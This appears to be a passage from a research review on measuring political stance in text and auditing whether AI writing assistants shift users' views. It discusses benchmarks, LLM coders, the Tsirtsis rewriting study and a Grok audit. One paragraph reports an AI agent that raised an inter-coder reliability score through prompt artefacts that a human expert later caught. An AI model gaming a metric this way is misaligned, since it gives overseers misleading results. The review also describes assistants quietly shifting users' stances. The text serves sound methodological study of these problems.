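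Spelling matters especially in an audit because unassisted posts contain more mistakes than assisted ones. If mistakes push a classifier toward "against", an assistant that only corrects spelling will seem to make people more favourable. Newer language models may well handle typos better, but an auditor can easily test for this effect by correcting the spelling in some unassisted posts and scoring them again.

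The small loss in accuracy from translation may hide a larger number of changed labels. If ten labels out of a hundred change from right to wrong and eight change from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only two points even though 18 labels have changed. All 18 could have shifted toward the same stance, for example from "against" to "in favor".

Translation also altered the meaning of many texts. When Schiller and colleagues compared a sample of translations with the originals, only 63% meant the same thing. In the three datasets with the least faithful translations, the combined model's score still fell by only about 6%. The researchers took this as further evidence that the model relied on certain words more than on the meaning of the sentence. (A translation can garble a sentence without changing its side, so some of the labels may still have been correct.)

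### Tone, quotation and indirect opinions

Tone predicts stance poorly, as the tests with perfect sentiment labels showed. Information about tone can even make a classifier worse. When Mohammad and colleagues added information from lists of positive and negative words to their word-sequence classifier, its score fell from 69.0 to 66.8. Better design can reduce the confusion between tone and stance. Allaway and McKeown designed a classifier for VAST that relied less on tone, and they report that it also handled sarcasm better.

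Classifiers have more difficulty when a text expresses its stance indirectly, by praising or criticising something else. The 2016 competition scored such tweets separately.

| Tweets | Opinion is about the target | Opinion is about something else |
|---|---|---|
| Five targets: organisers' classifier | 74.5 | 43.2 |
| Five targets: always guessing the most common stance | 71.3 | 41.3 |
| Trump: best team | 67.2 | 25.8 |
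| Trump: always guessing the most common stance | 35.2 | 25.5 |

Tweets about something else are harder to interpret, but that explains only part of the drop from the first column to the second. For the five targets, more than half of these tweets belonged in "neither", which lowers the score of anyone who guesses a side, so it is fairer to compare the classifiers with guessing. On the Trump tweets, the best team beat guessing by 32 points when the opinion was about Trump, but by only 0.3 points when it was about something else. A classifier with this weakness could miss an assistant that argued against a policy by praising the alternative.

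Stance classifiers may also misread quotations. Coders labelling the 2016 tweets had instructions to treat a tweet that echoed someone else's view as sharing it if they couldn't otherwise tell the writer's stance. That is sensible for a retweet, but it could teach a classifier to treat reported opinions as endorsements. For example, if an assistant adds "opponents say the tax will cost jobs" to a post in favour of the tax, such a classifier might score the post as less favourable, even if the writer is about to answer the objection. This risk follows from the coding rules, but the competition's results don't show how often the error occurs.

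### Few real examples of neutrality

A classifier can learn little about neutral writing from the benchmarks. The 2016 competition put neutral tweets in the same category as tweets that gave no clue to the writer's stance, and the latter made up nearly all of the category. P-Stance dropped the category.

VAST has a neutral label, but only 350 of the neutral examples came from coders. Allaway and McKeown created nearly 4,000 more by pairing comments with randomly chosen topics that the comments didn't discuss, such as a comment about medical websites with the topic "home schoolers". A classifier can learn to recognise these mismatches without learning to recognise a balanced argument.

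Stance classifiers need to recognize balanced essays because some assistants may make essays more neutral, as Abdulhai and colleagues' results suggested. A classifier trained on P-Stance would have to label a balanced essay as for or against. The training data for one trained on VAST would include many irrelevant comments but few balanced ones.

### Do newer models still fail?

Language models released in 2025 and 2026 still have trouble with some of this. *MMDS-Bench* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 of them on 3,482 pairs of social media posts and replies, all containing images. The models had to classify how each reply responded to its post, using seven labels such as "agree", "disagree" and "elaborates". More than half of the replies relied mainly on sarcasm, memes or other non-literal expression.

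| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.9% | 42.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 37.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.6% | 41.5 |

The gap between accuracy and macro-F1 means even the best of these models did well on common labels and poorly on some rare ones. On a subset of 800 pairs, Ding and colleagues also had language models grade each model's explanations from 1 to 5. Gemini's explanations averaged 4.9 for understanding each message, but 4.3 for working out how the reply related to the post. This resembles the old problem with targets, where a model can understand a text and still misjudge what it implies about something else.

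These results don't show how current models would do on an ordinary essay, because memes are harder to classify than plain argument, choosing among seven labels is harder than choosing among three, and all three companies have since released stronger models. Ding and colleagues note that recent studies of text also find that tone and biases about particular targets can distort language models' stance labels. Both problems have therefore persisted in newer models than those in which researchers first found them, though it isn't clear how large they are in the newest ones.

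The training data of newer language models may include the 2016 tweets and their labels, which have been freely available online for a decade. A high score could then partly reflect memorization. An auditor can avoid this by using recently written texts whose labels aren't public.

### Why a benchmark score does not license an audit

Even a perfect benchmark score wouldn't show that a classifier can measure influence. Suppose an assistant moves a group of posts from 60 to 75 on the stance scale. A classifier that always picks the right side labels them all "favour" before and after, so the measured influence is zero.

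Counting changes of side also gives a poor estimate of influence, because the count depends on where the posts started. Suppose an assistant raises every post's stance score by 10 points. If 30% of the posts started between 40 and 50, about 30% will change sides, but if only 5% started there, about 5% will. The assistant would seem to have one sixth of the effect in the second case, even though its influence is the same.

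A classifier's confidence gives a finer scale than its label, but benchmarks don't test that scale. A classifier could reach 100% accuracy by putting every post on the correct side and still rank the favourable ones almost at random.

Benchmark texts also differ in length. Most are tweets or single sentences, while the posts in Röttger and colleagues' experiment had at least 100 words. Schiller and colleagues cut every input after 100 word fragments to save memory. In an early test on news articles, this lowered the score by less than two points. But in an essay that weighs both sides before reaching a conclusion, the cut could remove the conclusion.

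The benchmark texts are human writing, so a good score on them doesn't show that a classifier will make the same errors on AI-assisted text as on unassisted text.

### What a suitable benchmark would contain

A benchmark for audits would test whether a scorer measures the difference in stance between paired texts. Some pairs would differ only in ways that shouldn't affect the score, and others would differ in stance by a known amount.

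| Change between the two versions | Change in stance that the scorer should find |
|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | None |
| Smoother wording, same claims | None |
| An objection quoted and then answered | The small change, if any, that readers see |
| "Some good" becomes "great good" | A small move toward "in favour" |
| A one-sided post becomes balanced | A move toward 50 |

The "known amount" would have to come from many careful readers who rate how strongly a text takes a side, not just which side it takes. The texts should be as long as real posts and essays, and some should appear with several targets, as in Kaushal and colleagues' rebuilt collection. The benchmark should keep the texts on which readers disagree and report the disagreement. Its main results would be the average error in the measured differences and the size of any false shift in pairs that differ only in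 polish.

Some of the ratings needed to test whether a classifier's confidence rises with the strength of a stance may already exist. Allaway and McKeown's workers used a five-point scale, which the researchers reduced to three labels. Joseph and colleagues did the same with election tweets in the *ConStance* experiment. Researchers could use the original five-point ratings, although three ratings per text would give only a rough measure of strength.

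Newer benchmarks cover more subjects but don't measure stance in finer detail. For *A Benchmark for Cross-Domain Argumentative Stance Classification on Social Media*, Yuan, Xi and Singh (2025) assembled 30,961 arguments about 4,498 claims in 21 domains, using platform rules, expert-curated material and language models instead of human coders. The benchmark helps to test whether a classifier works on many subjects, but it has no human ratings of how strongly each argument takes its side.

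Röttger and colleagues' paragraphs come closest to what an auditor needs, since they are long enough and readers rated the degree of stance in both the assisted and unassisted versions. The average error of the model that predicted those ratings is also more useful than an F1 score. But the collection has no pairs that differ only in polish, so a scorer could closely match the readers' ratings because confident prose affects both in the same way.

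## Can a language model replace the human coder?

An LLM coder needs no labelled training set, only written coding rules and the text to be scored. Recent models agree with people about individual texts roughly as often as people agree with each other. That level of agreement is not enough for an audit, because the result depends on small differences between groups of texts. A model can label most texts correctly and still get those differences wrong.

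### From codebook to score

The rules go into a codebook, which defines the target and the labels and explains how to handle borderline cases. Goyal and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to label 6,232 statements from the online discussions described earlier. For each proposal, they gave the model six example statements with the reasoning behind each label. They then asked it to label each new statement as opposing, neutral or supporting, and to give a short reason.

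Researchers often set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. They may also run the same prompt several times to see whether the label changes, or use several models and take the median. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), a study of how the political wording of a question affects a chatbot's answer, used three models (Google's Gemma 3 27B, Cohere's Command A and Meta's Llama 4 Scout) to rate the stance of each answer on a five-point scale. Each answer's score was the median rating, so ratings of 2, 4 and 4 would give a score of 4.

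Tuning the prompt can raise agreement without improving the scores. Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse*, used a seven-band scale from 0 to 100 to measure whether cognitive scientists treat a certain kind of mathematical model as a description of the brain or only as a useful tool. An AI agent tried more than fifty changes to the prompt and kept those that brought three LLM coders closer to one expert's ratings.

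One early prompt reached a reliability of 0.81, but only because the LLM coders gave 99% of passages the exact midpoint of a band. Other early prompts specified a default band and roughly how common each band should be, so the models could agree by following these hints. Removing the hints lowered reliability by about 0.04, and the final prompt scored 0.76 on passages the researchers had held back. The expert found both problems, which the agent had no reason to look for because they raised the reliability score it was trying to maximise.

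### How closely do models match people?

The four students in Goyal and colleagues' study disagreed too often to supply correct labels, so the researchers used a held-out-rater test. They set aside one student's label for a statement, averaged the other three, and checked whether the model's label or the student's was closer to that average. With 40 statements and four students, this made 160 comparisons. The model's label was at least as close as the student's in 94% of them, but 114 were ties. Of the other 46, the model's label was closer in 36 (78%) and the student's in 10.

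That is a good result for the model, but the test favors neutral answers. If the other three students chose "oppose", "neutral" and "support", their average is neutral. A model that answers "neutral" on every difficult statement would then score better than any student who picked a side.

GPT-4o's labels also predicted changes in group members' opinions, which weren't used to produce the labels. When a group's statements were one point more supportive of a proposal, on a scale from 0 to 2, its members' opinions moved 1.6 points further in favour, on a scale from 0 to 10. Even members who hadn't spoken about the proposal moved 1.2 points further. Meaningless labels would not have predicted these shifts, though the result doesn't prove that the statements changed anyone's mind.

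*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) makes the broadest comparison. The three researchers, all doctoral students, and 13 language models applied the same codebooks to 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In the seven tasks on which the students agreed best, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the students. In the other seven, the students' alpha was only 0.28, and the same models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with them.

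The students had no training and did not discuss difficult cases, so a trained team might have performed better. The tasks were also yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text was an example of negative campaigning, so they didn't test whether a model can tell a mild stance from a strong one.

Smaller models can fall short of people. Mohanty and colleagues used Phi-4, a Microsoft model, to label stance in their news sentences. It agreed with one human coder on 73% of the sentences and with the other on 70%, while the two coders agreed with each other on 86%. When Phi-4 labeled topics, its average stated confidence was 0.91, compared with 0.80 for people, and it was just as confident about the topics that people found hard to identify. A model's stated confidence is therefore a poor guide to which labels need checking.

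### Which side of neutral?

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared their three LLM coders with three members of their team, who each rated the same 200 answers. The median human rating correlated with the median model rating at 0.85, while individual people's ratings correlated with each other at only 0.77 on average. But the two medians fell in the same category (against, neutral or in favour) for only 80.5% of the answers.

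Most of the mismatches were small. The medians were within one point of each other on 95% of the answers, so at most 10 of the 200 answers could have had medians on opposite sides of neutral. At least 29 of the 39 mismatches must have been between neutral and the mild position next to it. Such errors barely lower a correlation, because it mostly reflects the large differences between strongly opposed and strongly favourable answers.

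An audit may need to count how many posts an assistant moved from neutral to one side. If the original and edited versions of a post each have a 19.5% chance of being misclassified, and the errors are independent, both versions will be classified correctly for only 65% of posts.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that the choice of LLM coder can change a result. They changed politically loaded terms in a question, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", and counted how often this moved a chatbot's answer to the other side of the issue. For seven open-weight chatbots, the rate was 9.8% using the median of the LLM coders, but 7.8% using Command A alone, 8.4% using Gemma alone and 20.5% using Llama alone. The average shift in stance varied much less between coders, and a single coder's estimate usually differed from the median's by only about 0.09 points.

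Even 0.09 points can matter when the effect is small. Here are the average shifts for three of the chatbots.

| Chatbot | Median of the three LLM coders | Gemma alone | Command A alone | Llama alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Mistral Large scored as the most sensitive to wording with every LLM coder. But GPT-6 Luna appears four times as sensitive as Claude Haiku 5.5 when Gemma is the coder, and slightly less sensitive than Haiku when Command A is. An audit that ranked assistants by their influence could rank these two in either order, depending on which coder it used.

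The human check can't show which LLM coder was right, because it covered only answers from open-weight chatbots, which were easier to score. Pairs of LLM coders put 70 to 78% of those answers in the same category, compared with only 40 to 58% of the answers from the three closed-source chatbots.

### The texts that divide people

Models and people tend to have trouble with the same texts. Nakamura and colleagues compared the models' labels with one student's, separating the texts on which the other two students agreed with each other from those on which they disagreed. In the tasks with higher reliability, the models matched the first student on about 89% of texts when the other two agreed, but on only 66% when they disagreed. With two possible labels, guessing would give about 50%.

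Nakamura and colleagues argue that models and people often disagree because the text or the codebook is ambiguous, so a label that differs from a person's isn't necessarily the model's mistake. They tested this by rewriting one vague codebook. Agreement among the students rose from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64, and most recent models also agreed better with the students, although two small models did worse with the longer instructions. Ambiguous rules caused much of the disagreement in that task. The test is weaker evidence about the cases where everyone agreed, since people and models may share a misreading.

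Disagreement between models can still save work by showing which texts people should check. For texts that remain ambiguous, Nakamura and colleagues propose calculating the result twice, first with all of them in one category and then with all of them in the other. Suppose 60 of 100 assisted posts clearly favour a policy and 15 are ambiguous. The share in favour is then between 60% and 75%. If 50 of 100 unassisted posts clearly favour the policy and 15 are ambiguous, that share is between 50% and 65%. The assistant's influence could be anywhere from −5 to +25 percentage points, so even a modest number of ambiguous posts can leave its direction uncertain.

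Passages in the middle of a stance scale are especially difficult to code. When Kucuk and colleagues applied their final prompt to 6,858 passages, the three LLM coders had an ICC of 0.80 overall, but only 0.14 for the 859 passages in the three middle bands. Part of this drop occurs because passages from the middle differ less than passages from the whole scale, which lowers the ICC. But an audit would face the same problem with balanced essays, where a mild influence would appear as a small shift near the midpoint.

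Averages over whole articles did much better. Each article in the collection supplied about 33 passages, and the LLM coders' article-level estimates correlated at 0.96 to 0.97. As with human coders, though, averaging can't remove errors that go in the same direction.

### Names that change the label

Party names cause errors of that kind. Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the Austrian experiment on immigration statements with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3. They showed the models all 200 statements with each party's name and with no party name, and repeated this ten times.

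Adding the Greens' name raised the chance of a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points, and adding the name of the radical-right FPÖ raised the chance of a "negative" label by 17.2 points. Human coders hadn't reacted to the names of the mainstream parties, but the name of the centre-left Social Democrats made the models 6.7 points more likely to choose "positive". Telling the models to ignore party names did not remove the bias.

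Repeating the prompt did not reveal the bias either. The Llama models gave almost identical labels across all ten runs, with an alpha close to 1, while their agreement with people was far lower (0.56 for the better of the two). Taking the majority label from ten runs did not improve agreement with people for any model.

These models are now old, and newer ones may react less to party names. An auditor can easily check whether a model does by replacing each party's name with a neutral placeholder and scoring the texts again. If the measured influence changes, the model's scores depended on the names as well as the arguments.

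According to the University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, language models changed their judgement of identical texts when given the supposed source, and showed a strong bias against Chinese authors. An LLM coder, like a human one, should therefore receive the text without information about who or what wrote it.

### Different model, different conclusion

Two careful researchers might choose different models or prompts. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how often such choices lead to a wrong conclusion. The paper's term "LLM hacking" covers both honest mistakes and deliberate manipulation.

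They collected 37 labelling tasks from published studies, including stance detection, and ran 18 models with at least five prompts per task. They then used the human labels and each set of model labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos took right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels showed a statistically significant difference that the human labels did not, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

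GPT-4o, the most reliable model, found a false difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, it missed the difference in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in 4%. The paper's headline error rate of 31% is the average of the 26% and the combined 36%.

Someone who wanted a particular result could do far more damage by choosing among all the models and prompts. They could produce a false difference in 94% of the cases without a real one, and reverse 68% of the real differences. They could still produce a false difference in about 70% of cases using only the seven best models.

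These error rates count a model as wrong if human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, although the two estimates may be nearly the same. Errors were most common near the threshold of 0.05, but they remained frequent far from it. Baumann and colleagues also removed texts on which people disagreed, so the models faced relatively clear cases. Newer models would probably do better, though size alone had a limited effect. The error rate fell from 50% with the smallest Llama model to 37% with eight billion parameters, but only to 32% with 70 billion.

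Error rates also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some classifications of ideology and framing. In *Gaging LLMs’ strengths and weaknesses in political content analysis*, Puschmann and Meyer (2026) checked five classification models against 36,320 human coding decisions, some about stance toward climate policy in news articles. They also conclude that a task's complexity is crucial.

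High accuracy does not prevent wrong conclusions. In one of Baumann and colleagues' tasks, some labels had an F1 score of 0.96 and still led to a wrong conclusion 16% of the time. Suppose half the posts in each of two groups favour a policy, and a model labels 96% of the posts in each group correctly. If all its errors add favourable labels in one group and remove them in the other, measured support will be 54% and 46%, an eight-point difference between groups that do not actually differ.

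Even when GPT-4o correctly found a difference, its estimate of the size was off by about 40% on average, and only 2.7% of its estimates were within 10% of the human result. This is a serious weakness for an audit, which usually has to measure how much an assistant shifted the stance of people's texts, not just whether it did.

### Scoring an assistant with a model like it

An LLM coder may have the same political lean as the assistant. Suppose the assistant replaces "illegal immigrants" with "undocumented migrants". Many readers would notice a change in stance, but an LLM coder that treats the second phrase as the ordinary neutral term may miss the change or misjudge its size. Subtracting the original text's score from the edited text's score would remove a lean that shifts both equally, as it does with human coders, but it would not remove this error.

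Developers face this problem when they evaluate their own products. OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation of political bias used an OpenAI model as the grader. Anthropic's evaluation a month later used a Claude model, but Anthropic repeated the grading with OpenAI's GPT-5. Repeating the grading with another developer's model can reveal a bias that only the first grader has.

The three LLM coders in Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study had also written some of the answers, which allows a small test of whether models score their own writing differently. The researchers measured two effects for each model, one from loaded terms and one from loaded assumptions in the question, so there are six cases in which a model scored its own answers. Among the three coders' estimates of the effect, the model's own was the largest in two cases, the smallest in two and in the middle in two, as expected by chance.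 There is therefore no sign of a consistent bias toward their own text, though a small bias could easily go undetected in six cases.

Combining models from different developers protects against the quirks of any one model, but it doesn't always beat the best one. In the human check, Command A's ratings correlated with people's at 0.87, slightly better than the 0.85 for the median of all three models. The median is still a sensible choice, since nobody knows in advance which model will do best.

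The harder problem is that all the models make the same error. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), Mistral, Qwen and Zephyr labeled tweets about abortion. Human coders labeled 67.5% of the tweets as against abortion. Mistral and Qwen each labeled only 43.9% that way, and Zephyr 27.9%, because all three labeled many of the opposing tweets "none".

Taking the median could not have fixed this. The three models together gave about 116 "against" labels per 100 tweets, and a tweet needs two such labels for its median to be "against". The median could therefore label at most 58% of the tweets "against", almost ten points too few. Asking the models to reason step by step helped, but the best result was only 53.9%. The paper limits its conclusion to this topic, and stronger models may not share the problem. But the example shows that models from three developers can agree on a badly wrong result.

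### Checking the result as well as the labels

Some evaluations of chatbots check the LLM coder on very few texts. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) studied which politicians' posts language models support, using Gemma 3 27B to label the models' responses. Human checkers accepted 31 of 35 labels for replies and 28 of 35 for comments on quoted posts. With so few texts, the true accuracy for comments could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 90%. The checkers could also see Gemma's label while they decided, which may have made them more willing to accept it.

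A larger sample would narrow that range but wouldn't change what the check measures. A model can pass any one of the usual checks and still produce misleading results in an audit.

| Check | What a good result shows | How a misleading model could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority or consensus label | The model usually gives the label that people settle on | Its few errors all push the assisted texts the same way |
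| Held-out-rater test | The model is as close to the group as an individual coder is | It chooses "neutral" whenever a text is difficult |
| Agreement on the overall result | The model and people find the same difference between groups of texts | It shares the people's bias |

The last check is the most useful for an audit because it tests the number the audit will report, but it is also the least common. Baumann and colleagues used it. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared the estimated effects only between LLM coders, and used their human ratings to check individual answers.

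An auditor could have people score both versions of some posts and compare the human estimate of influence with the model's. On the 200 answers that people rated, the human and model medians typically differed by about 0.7 points, which gives a rough idea of how many posts this would take. If the gaps for the two versions of a post are independent, the human and model measurements of the change would typically differ by about 1 point. With 200 posts scored in both versions, the average difference would have a margin of error of about 0.14 points.

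With three people rating each text, that means 1,200 human ratings. This would be enough to show whether Gemma's estimate of 0.13 for Claude Haiku 5.5 or Command A's estimate of 0.33 was closer to human ratings, as long as the models disagreed with people no more on those answers than on the ones already checked. Since the LLM coders agreed less with each other about the closed-source chatbots, the number of ratings needed is probably higher.

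## Does a scorer still work when a text is part human and part AI?

An assistant that changes the stance of a text usually also corrects spelling, changes the length, removes hesitation and substitutes words it uses more often. A scorer that responds to any of these other edits can show a change of stance when there was none. The experiment by Tsirtsis and colleagues is a good place to look for this problem because they published enough detail about their scorer for others to test it.

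### How the scorer measures a rewrite

Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine language models to improve tweets from the SemEval benchmark and to draft posts from sentences in the UKP corpus. They told every model to keep the user's voice and meaning. For the tweets, they also asked the model to improve the post, polish it or make it more engaging. Each model answered each of these three requests five times, producing 15 rewrites of each tweet.

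The scorer combines the five embedding classifiers described earlier, which compare a text with the average favourable text and the average opposing text on its topic. The researchers used 20 texts from each side of each topic to set each classifier's weight and how sharply its confidence responds to a difference in similarity. The paper's scores run from 0 to 1 but appear here on the 0–100 scale.

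If *x* is the score of the original and *y* is the score of the rewrite, the change is *y* − *x*. The researchers estimated the average change for each model and topic with a mixed-effects model:

y − x = average change + effect of the original's side + effect of the original text + effect of the request + noise

The model includes an effect for the original post's side, so favourable and opposing posts can move by different amounts. If favourable posts rise by 4 points and opposing posts by 12, the average change is 8, with both sides counted equally. Like any directional average, it does not capture extremity shift. The text and request effects prevent 15 rewrites of one tweet from counting as 15 independent pieces of evidence. However, the model assumes the scores are correct. If the scorer adds points for polish, those points become part of the average change, and the interval around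 it does not account for this error.

The main analysis leaves out "flips", in which the rewrite scores on the opposite side of 50 from the original, because a writer probably wouldn't publish such a post. The flip rates, shown here for Google's gemma-3-12b and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, are still among the paper's most striking results.

| Model and topic | From against to in favour | From in favour to against |
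|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12b, feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% |
| gemma-3-12b, climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% |
| gemma-3-12b, Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% |
| gemma-3-12b, Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% |
| gemma-3-12b, atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% |
| gpt-5.6-luna, feminism | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| gpt-5.6-luna, climate change | 14.9% | 0.6% |

For gpt-5.6-luna, the highest flip rate on any topic was 21%. University of Oxford's summary of the research, *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, sounds as if most posts switched sides, because it states that the models "consistently changed the direction of posts on contested topics".

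### What the accuracy figures cover

On human-written texts, the scorer identified the correct side 90.1% of the time for UKP and 86.6% of the time for SemEval. Nobody labelled a sample of the rewrites, so there is no accuracy figure for the texts that supply *y*.

The accuracy figures include the texts that the researchers used to build and tune the classifiers. This probably makes little difference for most topics, which have hundreds of texts on each side. It matters more for climate change, where SemEval has 335 favourable tweets but only 26 opposing ones. The published accuracy and macro-F1 for this topic (92.0% and 0.798) are possible only if the scorer classified all 26 opposing tweets correctly and misclassified 29 favourable tweets as opposing. Because the researchers used those opposing tweets to build the scorer, the perfect result on them is weak evidence, and so is the 57% flip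 rate that starts from them.

The researchers ran one proper test on new material. Abortion appears in both collections, so they used the averages from one collection to score texts from the other. Accuracy on the tweets was 84.4% with averages from the UKP sentences, compared with 87.6% with averages from tweets. Accuracy on the UKP sentences was 83.2% with averages from the tweets, compared with 83.8% with averages from UKP sentences. The scorer therefore still works across web prose and tweets. But both are human writing, and a model's rewrite of a tweet may differ from the original in ways that web prose doesn't differ from tweets.

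### Regression to the mean

Tsirtsis and colleagues used only originals that the scorer had classified correctly, which can make stance appear to change when it hasn't. A noisy score includes random error, and this selection favours texts whose error pushed the score towards the correct label. The error is partly different when a new version is scored, so the score tends to move back. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

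Suppose a scorer gives a certain kind of opposing post either 20 or 60, depending on small differences in wording, for an average of 40. Only the posts that score 20 count as correctly classified. If an assistant then rewords those posts without changing their stance, half will score 20 and half 60.

| Type of post | Possible scores | Average of selected originals | Average after harmless rewording | False change |
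|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against, hard to classify | 20 or 60 | 20 | 40 | +20 |
| In favour, equally hard | 40 or 80 | 80 | 60 | −20 |
| In favour, easy to classify | 60 or 100 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Tsirtsis and colleagues sampled equal numbers of favourable and opposing posts, which cancels the false change if both sides are equally hard to classify, as in the first two rows. If the opposing posts are hard and the favourable ones easy, the average is +10, and half of the opposing posts flip while none of the favourable ones do. This pattern resembles the results for feminism.

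Leaving out the flips protects against false change better than balancing the sample does. In the first row, it removes the rewrites at 60, so the remaining rewrites score 20, like the originals, and the false change disappears. This works whenever the scorer makes the same kinds of errors on originals and rewrites. The researchers got similar results when they repeated their analysis with the flips included. This addresses the concern that they had discarded inconvenient cases, but the analysis with the flips is the one that regression to the mean can distort.

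A rough check of the published figures indicates that regression to the mean doesn't explain the flips on feminism. Something about the rewrites pushed the scores toward "in favour". SemEval has 268 tweets in favour of feminism and 511 against, and the scorer had an accuracy of 81.6% and a macro-F1 of 0.799. Those figures imply that it misclassified 64 of the favourable tweets (24%) and 79 of the opposing ones (15%). If rewording only changed which tweets the scorer misclassified, at most about 15% of the rewrites of opposing tweets would flip, and probably more of the favourable ones would. Instead, 61% of gemma-3-12b's rewrites of opposing tweets flipped, compared with 0.4% of its rewrites of favourable ones. Even the 19% for gpt-5.6-luna is hard to explain by regression, because flips in the other direction were so rare.

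### A change of position or of tone?

Some of the flips were clearly real. The researchers published several rewrites with their scores, including two that any careful reader would score as reversals. In one, a tweet containing the hashtag "#AbortionIsMurder" came back with "#ProChoice". In the other, a model missed the sarcasm in a tweet about cracking ice that ended with "#climatechangehoax" and returned an earnest post calling for climate action.

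Other examples are less convincing. One person tweeted that people kept asking if they were going to be a vicar and they were scared it might happen. The rewrite described this as "my destiny" and included a request for prayers, and the score on atheism fell from 23 to 6. The rewrite sounds more religious, but neither version contains an argument about atheism. The score for another tweet, "He became a slave to the cross that men could go free!", fell from 17 to 5 when a model expanded the tweet and added thanks. The tweet's position had not changed, but the new version contained more of the language of religious posts. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples can't show how common either kind is.

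The pattern across topics also suggests that tone played a part. gemma-3-12b moved posts in favour of five of the six SemEval targets, including both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. A political lean is unlikely to explain both shifts, but a habit of making posts more positive could. The same habit could explain why atheism was the exception, since many posts against atheism are expressions of faith, and a warm, hopeful rewrite may resemble them. Making a post more positive can also change its stance, since a kind post about a politician is often a favourable one. But a more cheerful wording of the same criticism should not get a higher stance score, and there was no test of whether it did.

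To check that the measured biases were not artefacts, Tsirtsis and colleagues gave gemma-3-12b seven political instructions, from "You strongly support conservative views" to the liberal equivalent, with no political instruction in the middle. As expected, the rewrites scored as more favourable to Clinton and less favourable to Trump as the instructions became more liberal. As the instructions became more conservative, the shift in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed.

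This planted-stance control shows that the scorer responds when an assistant's lean changes, but not that it gives zero when an assistant has no lean. If polish added 6 points to every rewrite, for example, the scorer could pass this control and still report a 6-point lean for a neutral assistant.

| Planted lean | True change | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | −10 | −4 |
| None | 0 | +6 |
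| Liberal | +10 | +16 |

The measured changes are in the right order and the right distance apart, but the ordinary assistant appears to have a lean when it has none. The results with political instructions therefore support comparisons between assistants well, but give weaker support to the claim that a particular assistant is biased. The study lacks a control set of rewrites that careful readers have judged to have the same stance as the originals. If the scorer found an average change in those rewrites, the researchers could subtract it. They suggest involving human participants in future work, partly because the scorer may make errors.

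### The audit of X's "Explain this post"

The same paper uses a different scorer to audit a feature on X that asks Grok, the platform's AI model, to add context to a post. The researchers took 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life tweets from SemEval that were still online, and gave Grok the prompt X had published for the feature. They collected five replies per tweet, each containing three one-sentence claims, for a total of 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 labelled each claim as for abortion, against it or neutral.

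When the tweet was pro-choice, 35% of the claims supported its side and 10% opposed it. When the tweet was pro-life, most claims supported its side and 4% opposed it. Grok supported pro-life tweets more often by an estimated 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

They switched to an LLM coder because their embedding classifiers were inadequate for Grok's many neutral claims. This is also a problem for the rewriting experiment, where the classifiers had to place every rewrite on a scale from "against" to "in favour". One tweet denied that Jesus was real, and its rewrite said that his impact on history was undeniable "whether you believe in his divinity or not". The score on atheism fell from 76 to 11, which is firmly against atheism, although a reader might call the rewrite neutral.

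An LLM coder can itself be biased. If GPT-5.4 had mislabelled a third of the pro-choice claims as neutral but none of the pro-life claims, a true pro-choice share of 53% would have appeared as 35%. The prompt's examples were also slightly uneven, because there were five for each label but one of the five "against" examples appeared twice.

The more persuasive result comes from removing each of the four guidelines in X's prompt in turn. Only the guideline telling Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives if necessary" significantly changed the gap, adding about 20 points (11 to 28). Without it, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Grok wrote all the claims and GPT-5.4 scored them all, so a fixed lean in the scorer would have affected the results with and without the guideline about equally. The audit therefore gives good evidence that this guideline shifted Grok's answers toward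 the pro-life side, at least for 78 tweets from a decade ago.

### More neutral essays and more extreme paragraphs

Abdulhai and colleagues seem to have found the opposite of polarisation. Neutral essays about money and happiness rose by 68.9% among heavy users of their assistant. This is a relative increase, so it doesn't mean that 69% of essays changed. Their significance test is consistent with a rise from about 42% of essays to about 71%.

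The comparison is small, and the heavy users chose to rely on the assistant heavily. The researchers gave 55 people access to it and 45 people none. Of the 55, 28 used it lightly or not at all to generate text, leaving 27 heavy users. If the 28 wrote neutral essays as often as people without access, then having access raised the share of neutral essays from about 42% to 56%, half the rise among heavy users. This estimate avoids comparing only the people who chose to rely on the assistant with the whole control group.

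The model that labelled essays as neutral, GPT-4o, came from the same developer as the writing assistant, GPT-4o mini. The essay question, whether money leads to happiness, also makes neutrality hard to define. One person who wrote without AI argued that money leads to happiness when it pays for food, safety and medical care, but not when it feeds insecurity. That is a definite position, but a scorer with three labels could easily label it neutral. An assistant that adds conditions like these to people's arguments may make their views more precise without weakening them.

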